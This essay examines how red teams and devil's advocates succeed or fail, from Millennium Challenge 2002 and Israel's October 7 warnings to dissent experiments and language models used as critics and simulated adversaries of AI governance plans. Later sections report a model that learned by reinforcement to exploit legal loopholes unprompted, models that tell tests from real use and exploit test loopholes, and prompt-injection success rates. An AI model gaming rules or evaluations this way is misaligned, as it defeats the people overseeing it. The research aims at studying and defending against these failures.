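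Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said that Van Riper had been free in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that the experiment and the live training could go ahead. Thousands of troops had already assembled, and sending them home after the first defeat would have wasted most of the exercise. But Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that Captain John Carman, the command's spokesman, also claimed the game had properly validated all the major concepts. He said that recommendations based on it would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

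The organisers could defend restarting the game, but not the claim of validation. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained the red side to secure a blue victory. Even then, the blue side missed some of its goals. The organisers could have reported the results of the free and restricted games separately so that readers could compare them. The early strike deserved an investigation, although it depended on the simulation's assumptions and so did not prove that real missiles would have sunk real ships.

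Two specialists who worked on the red side or supported the exercise write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that wargaming teachers now use the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame, and that the command never recovered its credibility. Van Riper later asked the command to explain publicly how the exercise had influenced official thinking about effects-based operations.

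### Israel's devil's advocate

By 2023, most of Israeli military intelligence believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. According to the army's later summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), officers had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war".

The head of Ipcha Mistabra, the unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view, disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that he set out his view in notes on September 21 and 26, in a speech at an annual assessment meeting on September 26, and at a weekly discussion in front of the head of military intelligence on September 27. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel's moves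 towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority threatened its position. On October 7, Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and abducting more than 250.

The account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after everyone knew the outcome. The published extracts give his reasons for expecting a confrontation but do not describe a mass ground assault, so a reader in September might have prepared only for another round of rocket fire. But he was right to challenge the central assumption that Hamas wanted quiet.

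The unit may have failed because it had become weak. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army had reduced the number of officers in the unit and the rank of its commander, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* says only a handful of staff remained. But the officer's notes went to decision-makers throughout the military and the government, so he didn't lack access to them.

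Warnings can be dismissed even when they don't come from a designated devil's advocate. Around the same time, a sergeant in an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote to senior officers that an attack plan was no longer only on paper. Nobody had assigned her to disagree, and she had evidence. A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

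Analysts give different weight to the other causes. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that psychology and military organisation explain only part of the surprise, because civilian leaders' priorities determine which warnings they pursue, discount or ignore. CTC Sentinel (2024) finds that problems accumulated at both the political and intelligence levels. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that an expert committee appointed by the army chief concluded that the army already had excellent intelligence but had not acted on it. The government has resisted a state commission of inquiry, which could have examined the politicians' role.

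The army chief accepted the committee's recommendations. Ynet reports that they include treating a surprise war as a basic assumption when planning readiness. If the army follows this, a future critic won't have to win an argument about an enemy's intentions to get the border properly guarded.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Psychologists have tested whether it matters that a critic is only doing a job. Charlan Nemeth, of the University of California, Berkeley, describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. They could choose among eight ranges, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest more than $525,000, and all favoured less than $150,000.

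The messages participants received were in fact written in advance. Some participants saw everyone agree with them. Others saw one person argue for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position.

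The second experiment tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Some groups had a sincere dissenter, and others had a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, opposed to the assigned argument, or known to match it. Only sincere dissent made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, even though the devil's advocate whose opinion matched the argument held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words.

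A separate study of 201 employees and managers had a similar result. Groups of three whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Despite these results, an assigned critic can be useful. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published since 1969. They mostly compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a counter-plan, and with unchallenged expert advice or a search for consensus. The laboratory experiments, mainly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mainly with managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

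A devil's advocate seems better than no critic, and a sincere dissenter seems better still. However, Nemeth measured participants' thoughts and solutions, not whether a decision turned out well, and nobody in her experiments had a career or a policy at stake.

Readers might discount an assigned critic for one reason in particular, which is that it has to object whether or not it thinks an assessment is wrong. Suppose 5% of an agency's assessments are seriously wrong, and an analyst who speaks up only when convinced objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the sound ones. An objection from this analyst raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to 24% (0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1)). An objection from a unit that has to contradict every assessment leaves the chance at 5% unless readers weigh the argument itself, which busy readers often won't take the time to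 do.

Dissent also has drawbacks. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams could find the best option only by pooling facts that different members held. Teams with a devil's advocate chose better than those that discussed freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. A meta-analysis of top managers, *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, found that disagreement over strategy harmed their relationships and disrupted how they shared information.

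*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, brings together research on teams more generally. Its *Online Appendix* reports correlations with performance of −0.09 for disagreement about the task and −0.28 for personal conflict. The first figure is close to zero, and poor performance may itself cause arguments. An organiser should therefore worry more about disagreement over a plan becoming personal than about the disagreement itself.

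### The same risks in reviews of AI plans

The historical cases suggest six ways a red team can fail. The table lists each one next to a documented fact about the review of AI plans.

| Cause of failure | Historical example | Documented fact about AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided choice of members | The advisory board helped choose Team B | Staff of Open Philanthropy recommended many of the concerned participants in the AI-risk study it funded |
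| Dependence on the sponsor | Joint Forces Command judged a test of its own concepts | ControlAI co-hosted the sprint on *A Narrow Path*, and AI companies choose their reviewers and sometimes pay them |
| Restricted scope | Organisers forbade some of Van Riper's moves | Anthropic's outside compliance audit excludes "substantive outcomes" |
| Ritual dissent | The Israeli unit had a standing duty to contradict | None known |
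| No route to a decision | Israeli leaders received the notes but kept their assessment | Anthropic may send reviewers a risk report after executives have approved it |
| A rival policy to promote | Nitze helped found a group that campaigned for a stronger defence in the year he served on Team B | MIRI and the AI Futures Project each publish their own plan and reject parts of the other's |

None of these facts shows that a sponsor changed a finding, and the sprint's participants criticised ControlAI's plan severely. But a sponsor can influence who takes part. Readers can check for this bias without accusing anyone of dishonesty by asking whether the red team included anyone likely to reach the conclusion its sponsor least wanted.

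Where critics publish also matters. Much of the debate about Plan A took place on LessWrong, whose operator had helped with the plan. Hostile critics still posted there, but an objection that seems decisive to a diplomat or a trade lawyer might get little attention there.

Bias toward a rival policy is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because the people who understand AI plans best have usually written one or support one. Nemeth's experiments are a reason to want sincere opponents, but Team B's members were sincere opponents with a policy to promote. Excluding everyone like that would leave mainly people who don't know the subject or are pretending to disagree.

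The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended panels that broadly represent expert opinion. Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the best case for its own reading of the evidence. For AI plans, several separate teams seem better. A mixed panel may settle for objections that nobody minds, and a single hostile team will tend to confirm what it already believed. Readers can give more weight to a flaw that critics with different aims find independently. For example, Dave Friedman and Tom Davidson prefer different alternatives to Plan A, but both doubted its threat to destroy data centres, for opposite reasons.

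### Safeguards

Micah Zenko, a researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015), recommends six practices. The person in charge must support the red team and be willing to hear bad news and act on it. The team should be independent of the people it examines but understand how they work. Its members should be sceptical without being impossible to work with, and should vary their methods to stay unpredictable. An organisation should use red teams sparingly, because constant criticism wears people down and becomes routine.

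The Defense Science Board's 2003 report on red teams contains similar advice, framed as warnings. A team can treat its task as a formality, lose its independence, or become too removed from decision-makers. It can also have too little contact with the people it criticises, or lose their trust by leaking. The leaks about Team B had that effect, and the Senate committee thought they reduced the value of the exercise.

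The evidence for these safeguards is mostly practitioners' experience. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned organisations to use an independent or a dependent red team and then compared their decisions. The experiments support using people who really disagree, but they don't show how to protect those people from a sponsor. The cases also suggest that relying on a single safeguard is risky. The Israeli officer had access to decision-makers, and Van Riper had seniority and a reputation for bluntness, but neither could make anyone act on what he found.

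Some precautions follow from these cases and would take the owner of an AI plan very little effort. Before a wargame of a treaty, the organisers could write down which moves they will forbid. If they have to change the rules after an early defeat, they could publish the result from before the change. When a reviewer attacks an assumption the plan depends on, a named official could reply in writing by a fixed date and say what evidence would change their mind. Janssen's proposed process for company boards already requires a separate written reply from management.

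If Israel's generals had been required to reply in writing to the warnings of September 2023, they could still have disbelieved them, but one general would have had to explain why Hamas would stay quiet while Saudi Arabia and Israel moved closer together, and to name the signs that would prove him wrong. The army may already have had some of those signs.

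## Can language models criticise plans or play the adversary?

A language model will object to a plan whenever asked, so readers learn little from the fact that it objected. The Israeli unit that had to contradict every assessment had the same weakness. But a model costs little to run and has no career to protect, so a plan's owners can use one on every draft.

A language model can be a critic that reads a plan and lists its flaws, or a player that plays a rival state, a company or somebody trying to evade the rules. Readers can check many of the critic's objections against the plan's text, but the player's moves are harder to check because nobody knows for certain what the real actor would do.

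Models have found real flaws in rules and put human players under useful pressure. They have also approved schemes that experts had deliberately broken. For now they are better at producing leads for people to check than at judging whether a plan would work.

### How GPS-Bench tests policy analysis

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing how well AI models predict the effects of AI policies. The researchers collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other official measures, and a curator checked the source of each. For 679 cases, human annotators used cited evidence to record whom the policy affected, what those actors did and whether the policy helped or harmed them. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used mainly for training.

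The model under test gets a policy's name and summary, without any words that reveal the policy's outcome. It predicts whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. The test cases date from 2024 or later.

A model that read only the bill scored 0.80 at predicting whether the bill would pass, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Guessing from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86. The model beat that only when it also received a list of events that led up to the bill, which raised its score to 0.89.

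None of these scores measures how well a model finds flaws. For that, Le and colleagues describe an earlier system built on 57 cases, 30 of them from other fields such as nuclear weapons and finance. They wrote each case as a chain: a gap in the rules, the capability or hazard that gets through it, the control that fails, and the harm that follows. They then assigned each chain to one of seven failure pathways.

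| Pathway | What goes wrong | One of the researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The actor that matters most is outside the rule's reach | Ships under flags of convenience |
| Enforcement gap | People can see a violation, but nobody has the power to stop it | Delegated oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Capability leakage | The holder of a dangerous capability loses control of it | A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network |
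| Open-weight proliferation | Nobody can recall a model after its public release | The leak of Meta's Llama models |
| Governance lag | Institutions respond more slowly than the hazard grows | The late declaration of an Ebola emergency |
| Rivalry acceleration | Rivals can't verify each other's restraint, so they speed up | The Anglo-German naval race |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no fallback | The 2003 blackout in North America |

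### A stress-test memo on compute reporting

The system can turn such a chain into a short memo. Le and colleagues give an example about a rule that requires domestic computing providers to report large training runs. In the memo, the rule's likely failure is foreign free-riding. The reporting duty falls on whoever hosts the computers, so a developer can rent computers abroad and the regulator never learns of the run.

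The memo also describes higher fines for domestic providers as a weak repair, since they would do nothing about a run in another country. Better options could include agreeing with other governments to share reports, monitoring chip supplies, or requiring providers to verify who their customers are. A final note calls the choice of pathway relatively stable but leaves the exact repair to policy and technical experts.

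This is sound advice, and the point about fines could save a ministry from an easy mistake. But the advice is general, since the same objection applies to almost any national rule on an industry that can move abroad. The drafters of the twelve-state treaty in the earlier premortem could have raised it without help. In their premortem they found more specific problems, such as a run divided among three sites and a registry with too few analysts. The comparison is a little unfair, since the memo's rule is only one sentence long and has no definitions or staffing plan to criticise.

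The memo isn't a test of the system either, because one of the researchers' worked examples is a domestic compute-reporting rule with the same pathway and missing link.

### What the pathway labels rest on

The labels in the 57 cases are the researchers' own judgements. In one of several checks, the researchers asked a model to refute each of the five links in every chain, including the last two, which connect the harm to a pathway and the pathway to the missing safeguard. No chain survived in full. After the researchers added the reasons behind each link, 27 of the 57 survived. This shows that the labels can be defended once someone has argued for them, but not that they are correct.

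Official inquiries provide a better check. For 11 well-known failures, including Fukushima and Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, the researchers compared the labels with the failed safeguard that an inquiry had identified. A model given only neutral facts chose the same safeguard as the inquiry in 8 of the 11 cases. The researchers had labelled 8 of the 11 themselves, and their labels matched the inquiry's finding in only 4. However, the model may have recognised some of these events and reproduced the inquiry's findings from its training data.

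The researchers also tried the scheme on 26 incidents from a public database. In 20 of them, one of the model's top two pathways matched a label derived from the facts of the incident. But when the researchers let the model answer "other", it assigned only 7 of the 26 to a pathway, so much of the earlier agreement was on incidents that the scheme didn't fit. A critic that has to pick a flaw from a list will pick one even if none applies, so its instructions should always let it answer "none".

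### Finding loopholes in laws and tax rules

Finding legal loopholes requires more precise criticism from models. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, had lawyers plant serious flaws in real statutes. In one example, small changes to the definitions looked harmless but greatly narrowed the law's obligations and safeguards. Each flaw took an expert 3 to 10 hours to prepare. Six models received the original and altered texts and had to find the flaw before the law took effect. The best model found it 10% of the time, and the others between 2% and 7%.

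Flaws like these occur. Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but people realised only in 2017 that several sitting members, including the deputy prime minister, might be ineligible. The resulting disruption lasted about 18 months.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether two models could devise tax schemes from scratch, given the laws and goals behind 36 known schemes. A tax lawyer judged that 11 of the better model's 36 schemes would work. One of them appeared to be entirely new. A tax authority could use this kind of search to close loopholes before anyone used them, but a taxpayer's adviser could run the same search. The researchers therefore published only five of their 36 cases and shared the full set with the US tax authority.

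A different approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have software search through the possible moves. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole this way in one case study. Language models were too unreliable at the translation, so people had to do much of it. Translating by hand might be worth the effort for a treaty with a few dozen clauses.

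All these results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and today's models would probably score higher. The gap between the studies is still informative, because a model can invent a working scheme with one good idea, but to find a planted flaw it has to identify the particular clause that matters.

### A model as evader

A model used as a player may find loopholes without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, removed the fixes and built a simulation of each. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for better results. The model saw the rules and how outcomes would be scored, but was not told to exploit anything.

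Its strategies matched 61% of the loopholes that the real authorities had closed. The same model without the extra training matched 54% with the same number of attempts. Another language model ran the simulations and judged which strategies matched, though human reviewers agreed with it on 93 of 100 examples. The model's original training data may also have described some of these loopholes, so the figures could overstate how well it would do with a new law.

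When one loophole was closed, the model moved on to subtler ones. This may be the most useful result for people drafting a treaty. If they use a model to look for ways around the treaty, they should run it again after every fix.

### A model as Russia

Predicting a government is harder than searching for loopholes, because the government's objective is unknown. Two studies from 2024 gave early reasons for caution. Rivera and colleagues had models play all the countries in simulated crises, and the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both models and national security experts. The models and the experts behaved similarly overall but differed in some specific choices.

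*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a more recent game that had the opposite problem. George Mason University's National Security Institute held it in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

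The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russia's priorities and to institutions such as the security services, and penalised escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. On each of five turns, the model had to produce one national decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its output only for obvious errors.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model playing Russia sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés then split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public. That split shows planners where the allies' interests diverge, even if the real Russia would have acted differently.

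The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's play afterwards. They recognised its preference for ambiguous, deniable pressure. But one specialist described it as logical and measured, which the Kremlin is not always thought to be. It made no nuclear threats and never tried a private approach from one leader to another. Some players also thought it kept up the pressure whatever NATO did.

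It also made factual mistakes. It justified a "safety zone" by citing a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, and the Latvian attaché noticed. It offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make.

Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty in the prompt and partly to the model's training on reasoned prose. The first explanation matters for anyone using such a game to test a plan, because if the organisers reward restraint and the model shows it, they have learned only how the model responds to their prompt. There was only one game, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

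Le and colleagues had the same difficulty when they had models play 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the 2022 US limits on chip exports. The players formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each player to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did so. Somebody testing Plan A this way could make a US–China deal look impossible or quite easy by changing a sentence in the models' instructions.

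Organisers can test whether a model escalates as people do by giving it and a group of experts the same briefing and comparing how often they choose each kind of move. They can then change the penalty, or the sentence about rivals, and see whether the plan's outcome changes.

### How model critics go wrong

Plausible but generic objections are probably the most common nuisance. Le and colleagues found that a simple keyword-matching program chose the same pathway as they had in 54% of their cases, almost as often as a language model did (56%). Naming a likely type of failure may therefore require little understanding of the plan. The plan's owner can test an objection by checking whether it applies equally well to a different plan. "Companies will move abroad" would still apply, while "the notice period is longer than the training run" usually wouldn't.

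A more dangerous fault is agreeing with the author. Blair-Stanek and colleagues broke each of their 36 tax schemes by changing one step. Three reasoning models each rated between 12 and 20 of the broken schemes as at least "potentially viable", and a simpler model rated 31 that way. Earlier in the work, models had invented facts that would make a broken scheme work. A model reviewing a treaty could do the same, for example by assuming that inspectors have a power the text never gives them.

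That study didn't vary who had supposedly written the scheme, which would be the direct test of deference. Readers can run this test by submitting the same plan once as their own work, once as a rival's and once with no author named. If the model finds four serious flaws when the plan is attributed to the rival and one when it is attributed to the reader, the attribution is affecting the review.

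The wording of the question matters too. None of the reasoning models called any of the broken tax schemes "correct", but the researchers had revised the broken steps until none did. Le and colleagues tested wording more directly by describing 48 real policy decisions in three neutral ways and having a model forecast each outcome. Its accuracy was 81%, 79% and 73%, and four forecasts changed between yes and no. The forecasts were fairly stable, but a person who asks only once won't know whether a given objection would survive rewording. Even identical prompts can give different answers. The obvious precaution is to reword the question several times and track which objections return.

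An objection that a model raises in every run may still be wrong, because the runs share the same assumptions. They can also all miss the same flaw. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of missing a flaw. If its misses were independent, five runs would all miss the flaw only about 3% of the time. If it misses the flaw because of something it always takes for granted, the chance that every run misses it stays at 50%, even with a hundred runs.

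The same problem affects panels of simulated experts. In 14 of 15 cases, Le and colleagues' system chose the policy that was most popular among five "experts". But the experts were also language models, and the researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show agreement with people. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, but those models learn from much of the same text. A better test would be to add a few human reviewers and count the flaws that only they find.

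### Convincing and correct

A model's critique may also persuade people more than it should. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

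The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. But speed and volume don't make a claim true. A minister who receives 40 fluent objections to a treaty may abandon it because nobody has time to answer them all, even if 38 are mistaken.

These were live conversations, and a written review may have less effect. Still, given the result, it seems an easy precaution to limit the model to a few short objections and require each to cite the clause it concerns and a fact that would refute the objection. Somebody should check those facts before the plan's owners read the critique.

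### When a company's model reviews rules for that company

A government that asks a commercial model to criticise an AI law is consulting a product of one of the companies the law would regulate. The company could train the model to favour its interests, or unintentionally give it the company's outlook. It could also bias the model against itself by training it to appear tough on its maker. Using the company's service may also mean sending the company a confidential draft.

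Le and colleagues' work shows how easily this situation arises. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce supplementary labels on who gains and loses from AI policies, and their collection includes California bills that affect Anthropic. Nearly all their main results rely on human labels, which limits the danger. But they checked their failure pathways with a second Anthropic model, so the check couldn't reveal a bias both models shared.

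None of this is evidence that the labels favour Anthropic. Reviewers could test for such a bias by writing pairs of rules that differ only in which company they burden, then giving them to models from several developers. If each model finds more faults in the rule that burdens its own maker, that would show the bias. For a secret draft, reviewers could run an open-weight model on their own computers.

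### A planted-flaw test

Before relying on a model critic, people can test it on flaws they already know about. Sadler and Sherburn did the difficult half of this by counting how often models found the planted flaw, but they don't report how often the models objected to something harmless. Le and colleagues' results show why both counts matter. When they asked a model which kinds of actor were involved in their 57 cases, it correctly named 117 and missed only 8, but also named 80 that didn't belong.

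A small version takes a day or two:

1. Write two short plans that the model can't have seen, and ask people who know the subject to repair any flaws they find. These are the sound copies.
2. Make a second copy of each plan and plant ten flaws in it. Some should appear only when a reader combines two clauses.
3. Write down what a critic has to say to count as having found each flaw.
4. Give the model each copy in a separate session, with the same prompt, and tell it that the plan may have no serious flaws.
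5. Have somebody who didn't plant the flaws mark the objections. An objection to a flawed clause is a hit if it identifies the planted problem, and an objection to the sound version of that clause is a false alarm. Other objections go on a separate list, because some may be real flaws that nobody planted.

For the compute-reporting treaty, the altered clauses might look like this:

| Sound copy | Flawed copy | What goes wrong |
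|---|---|---|
| The limit covers all the computing power a run uses, at every site | The limit applies to each site separately | A company divides a run among several sites |
| Companies report 60 days before a run, and analysts have 30 days to respond | Companies report 60 days before a run, and analysts have 90 days to respond | A warning can arrive a month after the run starts |
| A developer includes its subsidiaries and contractors | A developer is the company that sells the model | A contractor trains the model and reports nothing |
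| Any member state can order an inspection | An inspection requires the host state's consent | A government shields its own company |

Suppose critic A finds 14 of the 20 planted flaws but also objects to 10 of the 20 sound clauses, while critic B finds 10 flaws and objects to one sound clause. If one in ten clauses in a real draft is flawed, an objection from A raises the chance that a clause is flawed from 10% to about 13% (0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5)). An objection from B raises it to about 53%. B misses more flaws, but its objections are worth having a lawyer check.

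Twenty flaws are too few for precise figures. If B's actual false-alarm rate were 15% instead of 5%, which is quite possible after one false alarm in 20, the chance of a flaw when B objects would be only 27%. Testing more clauses would make the figures more precise, and the same counts can help estimate how many flaws remain.

The test also covers only flaws that somebody thought of and could write into a clause. A critic might find all twenty and still be unable to predict whether a government would stay silent about an ally's secret training run.

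## How can anyone tell whether a criticism of a strategy is right?

People who plant flaws in a plan can score a critic on finding them, but a real plan comes with no list of known flaws to score against. Readers can immediately check the parts of a finding that concern the plan's text or simple arithmetic. The rest is usually a prediction about what governments and companies will do, and the ways to judge it without known answers are all fairly weak.

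### How technical red-teaming gets its answers

Testers can see whether an attack on a model works by running it. They can repeat it to measure how often it succeeds, and run it again after the developer has tried to fix the weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) plots developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Among major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but stayed relatively high. The report also cites a project in which members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

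Red-teaming results depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 100 attempts have a chance above 99%. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Results also vary with the team's members, their instructions and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

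Failing to find a flaw proves much less than finding one. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

A model that passes a test may also behave differently in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. They found little evidence about how well AI companies' risk management, including red-teaming, works in practice. Technical red-teaming therefore has a ground truth for whether an attack works, but not for whether a model is safe to release.

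### One trial, and a late result

A treaty can be tried only once, and other treaties differ from it too much for a clean comparison. Plan A would take until 2040, so a critic who objected in 2026 might wait 14 years to learn whether the plan survived. Governments have to decide long before then. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave society unprotected.

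Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had chosen a different plan. If it rejects Plan A and AI then causes a disaster, people will still disagree about whether Plan A would have prevented it.

A correct warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose Israel's generals had believed the officer who warned them in September 2023 and reinforced the border, and Hamas had called off its attack as a result. The officer would have been right, but no attack would have followed his warning, just as if he had been wrong. AI developers rarely have this problem when they fix a model, because they can keep the unrepaired version and show that the red team's attack still works on it.

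### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished two settings in which people learn from experience. In a kind environment, they get prompt and accurate feedback, so their judgement improves. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing, late or misleading, and experience may only make them more confident. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century doctor with a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself while taking each correct prediction as evidence that his method worked.

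People who red-team strategies get less reliable feedback than people who red-team AI models usually do. A year of attacking models produces thousands of results, but a person who reviews treaties for 30 years may never learn which of their objections were right. Long experience is therefore weak evidence that a critic's instinct about a plan is sound.

Gary Klein, who invented the premortem, and Daniel Kahneman disagreed for years about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its patterns. A fire commander can meet both conditions, but a critic of a proposed treaty on superintelligence can't, because there has never been such a treaty. Readers therefore have to judge the critic's reasons instead.

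### Tests of structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies faced this problem first. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, US agencies put more emphasis on structured analytic techniques, set procedures for examining evidence and assumptions that include devil's advocacy and red-team analysis. If these procedures reliably improved judgement, a plan's owners could trust a finding partly because of the procedure that produced it.

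There is little evidence on whether structured analytic techniques make analysis more accurate. In a RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques. In their pilot review, reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than other reports did, but a broader report isn't necessarily more accurate.

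*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested whether the analysis of competing hypotheses makes analysts more accurate. In this technique, analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Analysts who had just learned the technique and used it on a probability task were slightly less accurate than untrained analysts from the same cohort who worked without it. The researchers did cut the mean error by 61% by statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another, then averaging them across analysts.

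That was one technique on one artificial task, so the result doesn't show that the others fail. It does suggest that an orderly procedure doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Averaging also helps little with a finding such as "the treaty counts each site separately", because somebody has to notice it before anyone can estimate its probability.

### Checking a finding in parts

A criticism of a strategy usually combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others. For example, Tom Davidson objected to Plan A by arguing that a collapse of the deal in 2033 could lead to an intelligence explosion lasting only days, and that governments might not destroy the new data centres in time to prevent it.

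| Part of the finding | How to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lets computing power grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 | Read the plan | Now |
| An explosion that would have lasted a year would last 15 days | Repeat the calculation (365 ÷ 5²) | Now |
| Each tenfold increase in computing power makes an explosion five times faster | Compare estimates and run experiments on AI research | Partly now |
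| A government would hesitate to destroy the data centres | Study similar decisions in the past, or run wargames whose players have little at stake | With certainty, only if it happens |

Davidson's warning depends on the last two claims as well as the first two, so correct arithmetic alone can't establish it, but the table shows where more evidence would help. Some findings don't depend on predicting what governments will do. For example, anyone can confirm, without knowing what the company intends, that the chip inspectorate's deadlines left enough time for a run to pass the limit.

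### Scoring forecasts of a plan's steps

Critics and owners can test the claims about behaviour by forecasting the plan's early steps and seeing whose forecasts are more accurate. Suppose the owners of the twelve-state treaty think there is an 80% chance that ten states will pass reporting laws within a year, and the red team thinks the chance is 30%. If the ten states do pass them, an observer who started out undecided between the two views should become about 73% confident in the owners' view (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3)). If they don't, the observer should become about 78% confident in the red team's (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2)). The result is useful evidence about parliaments, but little evidence about whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

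Strategic forecasts can prove accurate when someone checks them against what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. They could do this because the forecasts concerned events whose outcomes could be looked up later.

The fullest example in AI is the grading of *AI 2027*, which is a forecast rather than a plan, though many plans depend on how fast AI will advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their scenario with what happened and concluded that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. But they had expected the best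 score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%. They had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, and now estimate its lead at two months at most.

The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory on their original graph, which contained an error.

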